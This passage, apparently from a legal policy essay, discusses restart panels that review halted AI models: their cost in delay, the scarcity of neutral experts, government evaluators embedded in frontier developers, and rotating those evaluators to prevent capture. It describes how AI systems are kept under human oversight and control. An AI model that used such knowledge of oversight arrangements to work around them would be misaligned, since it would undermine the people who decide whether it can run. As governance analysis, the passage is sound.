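A neutral panel could still be too cautious, although written conditions and expiry dates would put some pressure on its members to justify keeping a model offline. The developer would also try to persuade the panel, so the law should ban private meetings between them and require as much of the argument to be published as security allows.

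### Cost, delay and scarce experts

A restart panel would make some stops longer. Suppose, using invented figures, that a stop costs the developer and its customers $10 million a day and the panel needs three extra days to understand the case. The panel would then add $30 million to the cost of each stop. To justify that, in every 100 stops it would have to prevent at least one mistaken restart that would have cost $3 billion. The panel would be hard to justify for minor incidents, so the law could reserve it for systems with many users or the ability to cause serious harm.

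Expertise may be harder to find than money. The engineers who know a model best may have worked on its clearance, and the rule from *Williams* would keep them off the panel. The Administrative Procedure Act offers a partial solution, because it lets investigators testify openly in cases they are barred from helping to decide. Engineers who had tested the model could likewise explain their results to the panel and answer questions without joining its private discussions.

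Governments could also place experts inside AI companies before anything goes wrong. Perez recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators in frontier developers, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Evaluators who already knew a company's systems could give an enforcer reliable facts within hours.

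But AI evaluators might also come to trust the people they worked with every day. Bank supervisors face a similar risk. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, GAO found that rotating the FDIC's case managers for large banks could limit close relationships with the banks' managers. Rotating evaluators could have the same benefit, though each replacement would need time to learn a new company's systems.
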